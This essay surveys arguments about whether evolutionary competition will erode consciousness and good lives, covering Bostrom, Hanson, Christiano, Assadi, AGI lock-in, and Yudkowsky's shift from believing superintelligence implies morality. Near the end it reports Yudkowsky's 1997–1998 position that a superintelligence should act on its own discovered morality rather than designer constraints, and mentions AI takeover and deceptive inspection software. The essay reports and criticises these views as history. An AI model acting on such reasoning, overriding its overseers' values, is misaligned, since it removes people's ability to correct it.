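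### Losing one's wealth and losing one's share

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing, for beings that remain conscious and still do things they enjoy. He distinguishes two ways rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents went extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but control an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

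The difference can be very large. Suppose that eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while rivals start with 1% and grow by 3%. After $t$ years the eudaemonic share is

$$\frac{99\times1.02^t}{99\times1.02^t+1.03^t}.$$

| Years | Eudaemonic share of wealth | Growth in their own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 471 | about 50% | about 11,000 times |
| 1,000 | about 0.6% | about 400 million times |

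By the end they have lost almost everything as a proportion and are unimaginably rich.

Bostrom still considered this a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. He also doubted that the eudaemonic agents could stop much stronger neighbours from taking their property. The first reason holds if the rivals gain their extra wealth by occupying stars that eudaemonic agents would have reached later, as in Hanson's colonisation race, but not if they gain it by creating things that would otherwise never have existed.

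Growth at 2% a year also cannot continue indefinitely in a world with finite resources. Once rivals can grow only by taking resources from others, those whose share is falling will also have less in absolute terms. How long the comfortable decline lasts then depends on how well the law protects owners. Someone who cares most about whether any good lives continue will find the second kind of defeat much less frightening than the first, but someone who wants as many good lives as possible will find it nearly as bad.

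### Whether efficient thought needs consciousness

The first scenario works only if an efficient mind can do without experience. People already do many things with little awareness of how. Experienced drivers, for example, can change gear while holding a conversation, though as beginners they had to think about every movement of the gear stick. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligent system might not be conscious, because it would not need slow, effortful thought.

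In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that Bostrom's argument ignores competition. Today's problems may be easy for a superintelligent system, but not the problem of outcompeting another superintelligent system for the same piece of land. If consciousness is useful for hard and unfamiliar tasks, competition between equals would keep it useful, so the pressure that was supposed to eliminate consciousness would preserve it.

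The opposing case starts from the premise that minds can be designed in many ways. Human minds evolved from the nervous systems of earlier animals, and they may be conscious only because that was the solution available to evolution. An engineer with other materials might get the same results without conscious experience. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, adds that pleasure and pain might disappear for the same reason. An artificial agent could choose its actions using an explicit statement of its goals, with nothing that corresponds to feeling good or bad. He expects the risk to be greatest for systems designed from scratch, but thinks uploads could also gradually lose their human form through a series of profitable modifications.

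Neither case rests on much evidence, because there is no agreed theory of which systems are conscious. The only widely accepted examples are animals, whose consciousness occurs with a particular kind of brain. Consciousness has survived a very long period of competition, which suggests that it is useful or that brains of that kind can't easily avoid it. Under either explanation, a different sort of machine could do as well without it.

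Even a small difference in how well uploads copy themselves could decide whether conscious or mindless ones prevail. If consciousness made an upload 1% worse at producing successful copies, and a generation lasted a day, the ratio of conscious to mindless uploads would fall to about a fortieth of its starting value within a year. If consciousness made them 1% better, the mindless ones would decline just as quickly. Bostrom assumes in his scenario that consciousness is a disadvantage, while believers in progress assume it is an advantage. Anyone who has no idea which assumption is right should accept neither conclusion.

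### Whether the best workers would be happy

The corresponding question for the second scenario is whether joy makes a worker more productive. Bostrom returned to it in 2014 and paid more attention to the case for optimism. He warned against imagining how a present-day person would feel in the same job. The owners of uploaded workers could adjust the workers' moods directly, with a digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners who cared only about profit would choose whatever mood produced the most work.

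The evidence from humans is mildly encouraging. In surveys around the world, most people call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has helped people function in many societies, it might help future minds too. But Bostrom pointed out that a mood that suited hunters on the African savanna need not suit software in an office. People may even have evolved to be more cheerful than is efficient, because looking cheerful made them popular.

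In a pessimistic version of the scenario, Bostrom suggested that happy workers might have too many ideas of their own. Workers who are anxiously determined to finish the job without mistakes could suit most employers best. He imagined a worker who runs at full effort on a steep treadmill for 49 years, with no break left before death. Such a life could be worse than no life, so this version is in one respect more frightening than an empty world.

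The optimistic side is at least as plausible. Uploads need never be hungry, ill or cold, and virtual palaces and beaches cost very little. If people do their best work when they are eager and absorbed, owners would have a financial reason to keep uploads that way. Bostrom allowed that such an economy "could be quite paradisiacal", and claimed only that nobody knows which mood would be more common.

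Alternatively, mood might make almost no difference to output. Natural selection would then not help the workers, just as it does not help Yudkowsky's starving elephants. But the workers would have owners, who can be persuaded by argument, and even a slight concern for others would be enough to make them choose happiness for the workers if it didn't reduce output.

Contented workers might still lack most of what Bostrom listed as making life worth living. A worker who takes intense pleasure in the eighth decimal place has no friends, no music and no curiosity about anything else. A hedonist would call this future excellent, but people who value love or knowledge for its own sake would see a great loss. The argument about happy workers only partly addresses their objection.

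### What else competition rewards

Competition does not always reward hard work alone. Schwitzgebel thinks competition will persist even in very optimistic futures. Even if our descendants could use 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, they would have only a finite amount and would eventually compete for it. He doubts that Malthus will be wrong forever. So far he agrees with Bostrom's 2004 view, though his post replies to a later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology could give them almost anything.

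Schwitzgebel disagrees about what the competition would be like. Evolution often favours partners who help each other, so superintelligent beings might cooperate on vast and beautiful projects. If they chose mates, they might prefer great artistic taste or kindness. Competition between groups might favour loyalty and inspiring leaders, and it would also give these beings difficult and important things to do, which people in a world without scarcity might lack.

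Bostrom's replies about signals apply to part of this. Beings that copy themselves have no mates to impress, unless they choose to combine traits with partners. Cooperation is more robust, because any beings who can do more together than apart have a reason to cooperate. But companies cooperate too, and by Bostrom's account the Mindless Outsourcers are extremely good at it. Schwitzgebel's list also includes obedience, which an owner may value more than the worker does. Competition would save the beings Bostrom cares about only if it rewarded kinds of cooperation that require someone to feel trust or affection, and not just the behaviour these feelings produce in humans.

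Schwitzgebel acknowledges that some technologically advanced futures would have no such reproductive competition. He guesses that they would be unstable, because a single lineage that began to multiply exponentially would restart the competition.

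## Whether selection can be stopped or steered

A lineage that starts to multiply without limit can restart competition only if nobody can stop it. Hanson's model of the frontier and Bostrom's two scenarios assume that nobody will be able to, and the strong claim needs the same assumption. Whether it is true depends on whether future beings could remove any of the conditions that selection requires.

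### What selection requires

Some people have hoped that advanced beings would take charge of their own evolution. Robert Bradbury suggested on an e-mail list that many technological civilisations would do so, and would come to prefer staying hidden to spreading. Hanson (2003) replied that creatures already direct their own evolution. For example, genes influence which mates people want and can raise the mutation rate in times of stress. This does not weaken selection, which acts on these tendencies too. He used "gene" to mean anything that shapes behaviour and passes to descendants, which includes parts of human culture and would include the memories of an upload that copies itself.

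Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter on life a million years from now, named three things that such an analysis needs enough of: stability of personality across generations, variety of personality, and generations. Personality must also affect how fast a lineage grows, and no authority may override the result. An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how these conditions fit together. Let $z$ be 1 for an agent with eudaemonic goals and 0 for any other, and let $w$ be the number of successors an agent leaves. The average $\bar z$ is then the eudaemonic share of the population, and in one generation it changes by

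$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance is negative if eudaemonic agents leave fewer successors than other agents. The other term counts successors whose goals differ from their parents'. Suppose that eudaemonic agents make up half the population and leave 1.9 successors each, the rest leave 2.1, and all goals pass on unchanged. The covariance is $-0.05$ and the average number of successors is 2, so the eudaemonic share falls from 50% to 47.5% in one generation. After 50 generations it is about 0.7%. An authority that controlled who could multiply might stop the decline by making the covariance zero or positive.

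Selection may be slow compared with other changes. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that many practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage survive today, such as restricting nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels. He thinks technology now changes too fast for the practices best suited to one period to spread everywhere before the next begins. If technology eventually stops improving, the same practices could stay advantageous indefinitely, and selection would have time to spread them.

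### Keeping rivals from arising

Bostrom sees two ways to avoid one of his scenarios if evolution is heading toward it. Eudaemonic agents could prevent other kinds of agents from arising, or they could change the conditions so that selection favors a eudaemonic life.

Copying mistakes look easy to prevent in software. Error-correcting codes can make them negligibly rare, and an upload can check several times that a copy is identical before running it. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of a self-replicating machine so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it.

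But Bostrom points out that new kinds of agent can arise without any copying mistake. Uploads that combine modules from different minds may get results nobody predicted. A perfect copy can also change its goals as it learns, improves its abilities or picks up new ideas from others. To rule this out, a society might have to ban enhancement, individual experiments and social reform, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

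Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would surely make many copies of themselves if they could, and would give up leisure to make more. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He concludes that prevention can help only in limited ways, such as through laws against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values. A law could instead let these people live but forbid them to copy themselves without limit, but that would already be a way of changing which traits selection favors.

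### Changing what pays

Bostrom denies that protecting eudaemonic agents would mean helping the unfit, because which traits help an agent to multiply depends on laws and other people's attitudes as well as on nature. A ban on outsourcing mental work could protect these agents, but it would be wasteful because his scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers a tax on outsourcing that pays for a subsidy to eudaemonic minds. A government could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own.

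To see what the subsidy would cost, suppose an upload that outsources everything earns 100 a year, one with a whole human-like mind earns 80, and income alone determines how fast each multiplies. If a fraction $p$ of uploads are human-like, a tax of $20p$ on each of the others pays for a subsidy that leaves everyone with $100-20p$. The tax is 2 if a tenth of uploads are human-like, leaving everyone with 98, and 18 if nine tenths are, leaving everyone with 82. Protecting a small eudaemonic population thus costs little, and Bostrom's minimum aim is only to keep its resources from falling to zero. He doesn't want to eliminate the other agents, because many would be harmless or useful. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might take a growing share of all wealth and still leave eudaemonic agents with more than they would otherwise have had.

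Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might fail to protect eudaemonic agents without a subsidy. An economist might doubt that these agents need one, since people who value friendship and music can spend their own money on them, and governments don't usually tax investment to make people consume more.

One is that property rights may be insecure. Agents that devote everything to growth could become strong enough to rob their neighbours, openly or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Even if they respected existing property, they could be the first to take unowned resources in space.

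Values may also drift. Suppose that in each generation one eudaemonic agent in a thousand loses its eudaemonic goals, none of the others gain them, and both kinds multiply equally fast. The covariance in Price's equation is zero, but after 1,000 generations only 37% of the original eudaemonic share remains, and after 10,000 generations less than 0.005%. The share would hold steady if as many agents gained eudaemonic goals as lost them, but there is no reason to expect a market to produce that balance.

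The remaining reason is free-riding. If eudaemonic agents survive into the distant future, everyone who wanted this benefits, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose that a million people would each give 1,000 dollars to guarantee the agents' survival, and that a 100-dollar gift raises its probability by one in a million. The gift is then worth a tenth of a cent to the giver, so a self-interested person keeps the money. Someone who counted the benefit to all million people would value the gift at 1,000 dollars and make it. The market's failure here therefore depends on how many people are altruistic and how much they own.

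### Why only a singleton might succeed

A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. He argues that nothing less could control evolution, in steps that can be set out like this:

1. If nobody intervenes, agents that give up eudaemonic life will outgrow those that keep it.
2. Preventing such agents from arising isn't enough, so somebody has to change what pays.
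3. Changing it in favour of eudaemonic agents reduces total production.
4. A power that accepts this cost will grow more slowly than rivals that don't.
5. A power that falls far enough behind will become marginal, die out or abandon the policy.
6. Therefore only a power without rivals can keep the policy going.

In the fourth step, selection reappears between countries, because a country can tax its own outsourcers but no authority taxes the countries themselves. Suppose two powers start out equal, but one subsidises eudaemonic agents and so grows by 9% per period while the other grows by 10%. After 500 periods, the second is nearly 100 times as large as the first. This takes five centuries if a period is a year, but in an economy of fast uploads a period might be a day, and 500 of them would take about 16 months. Bostrom adds that a power that foresaw this might drop its subsidy long before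 a rival could overrun it.

Bostrom presents the first step as a supposition and says that nobody knows whether it is true. The third step fails if eudaemonic workers are the most productive, but then they don't need protection. The fifth step is the weakest, because a power whose share of the world's wealth is shrinking may still keep everything it has if it can defend its borders.

Bostrom describes a way for some eudaemonic agents to survive without a singleton at the start. If a general war broke out, alliances would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an ally, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and adjust their motives. Coalitions would then bargain for members, and a eudaemonic agent that had joined the winners on good terms would be permanently safe, because its partners could not change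 sides. He regards the victorious alliance as a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route.

A singleton in this sense could also be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, or a widely shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. It might do little beyond protecting its basic laws, and it could allow novelty because it could step in later if something went wrong. Since the term covers so much, the conclusion is less startling than it sounds. It comes close to saying that competition between powers stops shaping the world only when some lasting arrangement binds all of them.

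Selection is difficult to stop or steer across interstellar distances. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the singleton would check new colonists more strictly, so that the chance of any one defecting approached zero. But if the number of new colonies doubles in each round and the chance of defection halves, the expected number of defectors per round stays the same, so the chance has to fall faster than the number of colonies grows, or loyal colonies must be able to suppress defectors nearby. The proposal also relies on copying a desire faithfully for millions of years, although Bostrom had doubted that eudaemonic agents could keep their own values stable. A desire to obey a few laws may be easier to preserve than a whole way of life, but he doesn't show that it is.

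Bostrom says that even if a singleton is the only way to avoid disaster in the end, which policies make sense now is a separate question, because a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Hanson's crucial era

Hanson agreed in 2003 that a power ruling all life on Earth might direct selection toward its own ends by deciding who lived and who died. But unless it also controlled the rest of the universe, it might eventually have to compete with powers elsewhere, and selection would then determine how much of the universe came to resemble it.

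In the 2008 chapter, Hanson asked when such control would have to be in place. As long as the region near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, forces sent from there later will be richer and better equipped, so they can punish disobedient colonists. Once growth and innovation slow down, colonists who left early have a head start and technology about as good as anyone's. The crucial era begins when competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible and ends when enough colonists with sufficiently varied aims are too far away to be threatened or rewarded. After that, Hanson argued, it would be too late to contain the competition.

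In the earlier toy case, where the frontier moves at $0.344c$, control quickly becomes impossible. A warship flying at half the speed of light from 1,000 light-years behind the frontier would need about 6,400 years to catch up. By then the frontier would have moved another 2,200 light-years and gone through more than 70 generations. At the rate of loss assumed in that example, almost no ship would survive a flight that long.

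Coordination could still overcome selection if it came early enough. Hanson imagines a stable central government that ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality, with each colonist working to prevent any change in neighbours, descendants and future selves. If they all wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow. He estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions, including the absence of such coordination, will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, which is a much weaker claim than that selection will rule everything. He declines to praise or condemn the world he describes, and thinks its colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

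In Hanson's chapter, selection has limited influence even where coordination fails. He assumes that a settled colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it. Colonists who stay behind can therefore keep what they have, and the first to stay largely determine who lives in the region long afterwards. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind, so he expects their character to be "somewhat arbitrary". Local selection may matter eventually, but he doesn't try to model it.

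*On Evolved Values* (2021), a blog post by Hanson, is more pessimistic about escaping selection, even under a world government. If a democratic government decides who may reproduce, he argues, selection will favour those who are good at influencing it, and under a dictator it will favour those who win his approval. With enough further evolution, he expects our descendants to know that they simply value having more descendants, because a simple, abstract goal adapts better to varied circumstances than a jumble of old desires. He sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk a slow "rot", so he thinks it is not worth doing. In an added note, he allows that there might be arrangements in which maximising reproduction also serves other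 values. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies are meant to create such an arrangement, but Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain one for long.

### When to expect an evolutionary future

Assadi treats who determines the future and whether it will be good as separate questions. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more poorly nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Nobody could have chosen otherwise on behalf of humanity, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world.

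He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. If none of them exists, he finds it hard to see what else would stop competition from deciding. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

$$P(\text{no government})\times P(\text{no coordination})\times P(\text{no defensive advantage}),$$

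where each probability assumes that the previous safeguards are absent. Someone who gives each safeguard a 40% chance gets a lower bound of $0.6^3$, or about 22%. To bring the bound below 1% with equal confidence in all three, a person would have to give each nearly an 80% chance. These figures ignore the possibility of extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI, for which Assadi would adjust the result downward.

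On world government, he notes that the largest unit of organisation has grown over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers. But no state has ruled the whole world, and even one that did so for a million years would cover only a small part of the time left to life on Earth.

Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place each day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Rival states have a harder problem, because they hide information from each other and can't bind their future selves. Assadi considers robots that two rivals might build together to enforce a treaty, but cites a 2015 programming contest as a reason for caution. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software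 that looked legitimate but would accept fakes. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during a real inspection, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

Defence can protect a way of life even if nobody coordinates. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept theirs because farmers could not reach them by sea. The expansion of the universe may protect groups of galaxies in the same way, but only after tens of billions of years.

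The calculation gives a true lower bound only if competition is certain to produce an unchosen future whenever all three safeguards are missing, which Assadi states as an assumption. That assumption may be false, since competitors might happen to want much the same future, or compete for a long time without changing what they want. Even if the bound is right, it doesn't support the strong claim by itself, because he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He also doubts that people can do much about such a future. Anyone who thinks competition leaves little room for decisions to shape history should be modest about what their own decisions can achieve.

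### Goals that copy themselves exactly

The main objection to all these arguments is that competition need not change anyone's goals. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that an agent that cares about the distant future has reason to survive, defend itself and gather resources, whatever it wants them for. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will first expand as fast as his rivals.

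In Price's equation, both sources of change disappear. Agents with different goals all expand in the same way, so the number of successors no longer depends on the goal and the covariance is zero. If they also copy their goals exactly, the other term is zero. Goals may still vary, but not in ways that affect growth, so the mix of goals stays as it began.

Christiano gives two reasons why this hasn't happened before. First, animals seldom work backward from a distant aim, so evolution had to rely on immediate rewards, as Yudkowsky described. Second, people cannot copy their values into their children. Organisations have the same trouble, since a foundation has to hire new staff, whose values gradually pull it back toward those of the general population. Machine intelligences might be free of both limits.

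Selection would still favour patience. If two equally rich owners each earn 5% a year, and one reinvests 95% of the return while the other reinvests half, the patient one is 77 times as rich after 200 years. Christiano thought people's wishes for the very long run are mostly altruistic, and so expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He admitted he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals. But someone who wants to fill the galaxy with copies of himself, or to make his enemies suffer for ever, can be as patient as any altruist.

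A commenter replied that the first agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. The commenter added that these agents would have to exist before competition had changed much, and that somebody would have to give them altruistic values. Christiano conceded that values could shift in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance of handling this at more than 50% but below 90%. He conceded less about efficiency, because a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This exception matters because a system that is slightly worse at planning but arrives years earlier might win that way.

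Postponing good lives also works only if the competition ends. An altruist who must always match his rivals' spending on growth never gets to create those lives, and his world looks the same as theirs from outside. Shulman could rely on the edge of the reachable universe to end the competition. In a war or a crowded economy, the altruist needs secure borders or an agreement, both of which are on Assadi's list of safeguards. Exact copying doesn't prevent waste either, since both players in Dai's game burn half of what they own even though neither ever changes its goals.

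To answer the objection, a defender of the strong claim must show that agents with stable, far-sighted goals will arrive too late, lose to cruder rivals, start with bad goals, or never be able to stop competing.

### Fixing the wrong values in place

The same technology could preserve bad goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do almost all human work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed descriptions of many different goals perfectly. Institutions built from AGI could then pursue those goals competently for millions, plausibly trillions, of years.

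Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way to stop or steer selection. A government gives an AGI the power to enforce a constitution and keeps copies of it in several places. Whenever newer systems take over some of the work, the government reloads the original AGI to check that they still hold to the original goals. It would be as if Americans could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means. This arrangement would remove the limit that death has always placed on how long a ruler's values last.

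Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on what this could mean under a global totalitarian state. Such a state would have no freer neighbours to show its subjects or its elite that a better life was possible. It could stop developing without falling behind anyone, and Caplan thought that "stagnation could easily increase stability". A regime with competitors would risk losing to them if it ruined its own economy, but a singleton would not. Bostrom wanted a singleton precisely because it has no competitors, since competition also puts a society at a disadvantage for spending on friendship and music.

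Ending competition therefore makes a good outcome possible, but not necessarily likely. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) thinks it is unclear whether competition or a unified government will determine the future, and expects that suffering would probably continue even if large-scale Darwinian competition ended. The outcome depends heavily on whether those in control can still discover and correct their mistakes. Bostrom's singleton could allow experiments and intervene later, but a regime sure of its values could use the same powers to forbid experiments. Partly because of this danger, Assadi suggests that working for coordination among several powers may be more promising than working for a world government.

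## What these arguments changed in thinking about AI risk

People who argue over which power should control the far future assume it will not turn out well by itself. But in the 1990s, some of the same people thought that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would find out what is right and do it. Old mailing-list messages and Yudkowsky's account of his own change of mind mostly point to a cause for this shift other than the arguments of Gould, Williams, Hanson and Bostrom.

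### Gould and Hanson on the Extropians list

Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg, Dai and Yudkowsky all wrote to the Extropians list, an e-mail forum for transhumanists. On 7 January 1997, Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, told the list about Gould's *Full House*. He would have expected arms races between species to drive complexity upward, but he noted that Gould and his sources insisted otherwise. Hanson replied the same evening that he had read this part of the book and "it made perfect sense to me".

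The next day a member objected that brains had grown much larger and that land animals as unintelligent as most dinosaurs probably couldn't survive now. Hanson answered that the largest brains had grown, but so had the largest bodies, and he saw no better evidence of a local tendency in brain size than in body size. Sandberg questioned whether growing complexity was the same as progress, since a more complex system need not be more efficient. Members of the list had thus discussed both Gould's doubt about Cause and the gap between complexity and value.

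These arguments did not change Broderick's expectations for technology. In a message that Hanson quoted, he cited a study of ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of the squid. The study found no bias toward more intricate seams in their shells, and no link between intricacy and how long a species lasted. Broderick thought the case against a biological drive toward complexity was solid but had little bearing on "purely cultural change". He expected the "Spike", his name for a coming explosion of technology, to come from ideas, not genes.

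Exempting culture from Gould's argument is reasonable. Gould ended *Full House* by saying that human culture can accumulate improvements in a way that natural selection cannot. But the exemption means that a reader could accept Gould completely and still expect a rapid ascent, driven by culture. Gould's random walk has no bearing on whether culture accumulates anything good.

When Hanson announced *Burning the Cosmic Commons* in March 1998, his summary called the values of colonists who fall behind the frontier "of interest" but did not say whether a universe full of such colonists would be good or bad. Dai wrote back about property rights and Leitl about squatters. Both treated the paper as a problem in economics and astronomy, and neither took it as a reason to give up hope for the future.

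### "The Powers will be ethical"

Five weeks before the list discussed Gould, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, replied to a member who had complained that talk of the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, sounded like worship. Yudkowsky wrote that his claim "The Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" meant superintelligences) rested on a theory of how minds handle goals.

Yudkowsky argued that most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Questioning such goals is useful to a mind, because if a tissue is within reach, it need not cross the room. Humans stop questioning when they reach goals that evolution or upbringing gave them, which Yudkowsky said were "simply manufactured without any justification whatsoever". A mind that questioned everything would therefore look for a goal that needed no further justification,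 which he called the Meaning of Life and compared to a First Cause. Such a goal would hold for every observer. Until the mind found it, finding it would be a sensible interim goal.

His one condition was that this Meaning must be able to override whatever goals the machine started with, so he opposed giving machines fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which might prevent this. He believed the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning. If human lives had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

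This view was optimistic, but it relied little on the idea that the cosmos tends toward a purpose. At seventeen, Yudkowsky already denied that evolution's goals had any authority, and he trusted reason to correct them.

Yudkowsky later traced that trust to his childhood. His parents had told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, particularly when he questioned their religion, and he concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He had used his intelligence to build his code of ethics, and he reasoned that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he described what he had once believed: "Surely, then, superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality."

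 By 1997 he had added a second argument, intended to work even for someone unsure that morality exists. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory in 2008. Let $p$ be the probability that life has meaning, and let $G$ be how much better it would then be to build a superintelligence than not to. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so the expected advantage of building is

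$$pG+(1-p)\times 0=pG.$$

This is positive for any $p$ above zero. The possibility that life is meaningless drops out of the calculation, so Yudkowsky concluded he could ignore it. He reasoned that because humans had failed to discover the meaning of life, the sensible course was to build something that could.

### Bostrom's objection in 1998

Bostrom told the list in December 1998 that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason for this to become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on its motives. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

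Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers would make mistakes, and that a mistake in a fixed value could be horrifying. For example, a machine told to preserve humans but given too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He preferred a machine that looked for correct answers, because its early errors might cancel out. He thought there was a 1% chance that constraints on AI would lead to a paradise where humans would otherwise be exterminated. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that the machines were kind to humans.

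Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms, but that its makers would have to make it want to act accordingly. He suggested safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other laws. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive and the universe has resources to spare.

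Yudkowsky was less certain than he sounded. In another message that month, he admitted that he could see no good reason for objective morality to exist. He hoped that there was an explanation at a level of intelligence so far above ours that humans would look like goldfish.

### The change of mind

In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the change to roughly 2000 to 2003. It began with a small doubt in 2000, which Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He could have dismissed this on his own premises, since respecting anybody's preferences would not be especially right in a meaningless world. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project, and he had thought no conflict over it could be justified.

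Yudkowsky was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Atkins would presumably prefer to stay alive in either case, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret having helped out of altruism.

The doubt damages the 1997 calculation. If $L$ is what people would lose, by their own preferences, from a superintelligence that found no universal morality and did not care about them, the expected advantage becomes

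$$pG-(1-p)L.$$

Building is now worthwhile only if $p$, the probability that every sufficiently intelligent mind will discover and follow morality, is greater than $L/(G+L)$, where $G$ is the possible gain and $L$ the possible loss. If the two are equally large, $p$ has to exceed one half. The answer depends largely on the case where some of these minds don't discover and follow morality, which had dropped out of the sum.

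Yudkowsky did not abandon his plan at once. He began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI in case it did not find one itself. He says his reasons mattered less than the work, which forced him to think technically for the first time about giving a machine values. According to a later summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, treating the fallback as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat that let him gradually reconsider his view of morality.

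Yudkowsky took the decisive step while working on a science fiction story that he never finished. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because natural selection is blind and intelligence can look ahead. For the story, he invented a physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by constraining earlier events, with no mind or evolution involved. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that this third example led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

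An optimizer contains a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. A different utility function would steer the future somewhere else, so intelligence described this way no longer seemed to lead toward any particular outcome. Yudkowsky then looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly, it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

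### Whether the evolutionary arguments caused it

The dates are evidence against a simple account of who influenced whom. Gould's and Hanson's arguments had both appeared on the Extropians list before December 1998, when Yudkowsky was still defending his old view there. By his account, he finished changing his view in 2003. Bostrom did not finish his essay on evolution until 2004, and Yudkowsky's essays on natural selection date from November 2007.

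The four posts of September 2008 in which Yudkowsky tells most of the story, from his childhood belief to his awakening, don't mention the evolutionary critics Gould, Williams, Hanson or Bostrom. He explains his change of mind by describing mistakes in his own reasoning. He had thought of utility as a substance that a meaningless world would lack, but if all outcomes in such a world are equally valuable, the calculation comes out the same whether each is worth 0 or 100. He had assumed that an argument able to compel any mind must be what humans mean by "right". He had also excused himself from defining "intelligence" and "meaning", and had examined his opponents' positions far more severely than his own.

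Natural selection appears in the story as one of his three examples of optimization, to show that something can be very good at producing results without having a mind. This is close to the "blind idiot god" of 2007, and his study of evolution probably made the general idea easier to reach. But the lesson he says he learned from it was about the nature of intelligence, and he had stopped treating evolution as a moral authority years before.

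The absence of citations is not strong evidence, because people forget what influenced them. Yudkowsky warns that he can't bear to reread his old writing and is unsure of the order of events. He was also telling the story to teach lessons about reasoning. He described the arc of his blog posts as "the letter I wish I could have written to myself". The evolution essays were part of that blog, so he may have thought they would have helped his younger self, which is different from saying that they did.

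Bostrom, too, doubted that intelligence leads to morality before he wrote about whether evolution does. His doubts in 1998 drew on the example of clever but wicked humans, and by his own account his essay about evolution had been half-written only since 2001.

Bostrom's essay changed little for some readers. He announced it in autumn 2004 on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded to discuss superintelligence, and described it as being about how "upward" evolutionary trajectories could lead to dystopian outcomes. For Michael Wilson, a member who was already worried about AI, the essay confirmed an earlier change in thinking. On 1 October he praised it for covering much of what he had been trying to say, and wrote that the attitude of creating a Singularity to see what happened was "deprecated", a programmer's word for something out of date.

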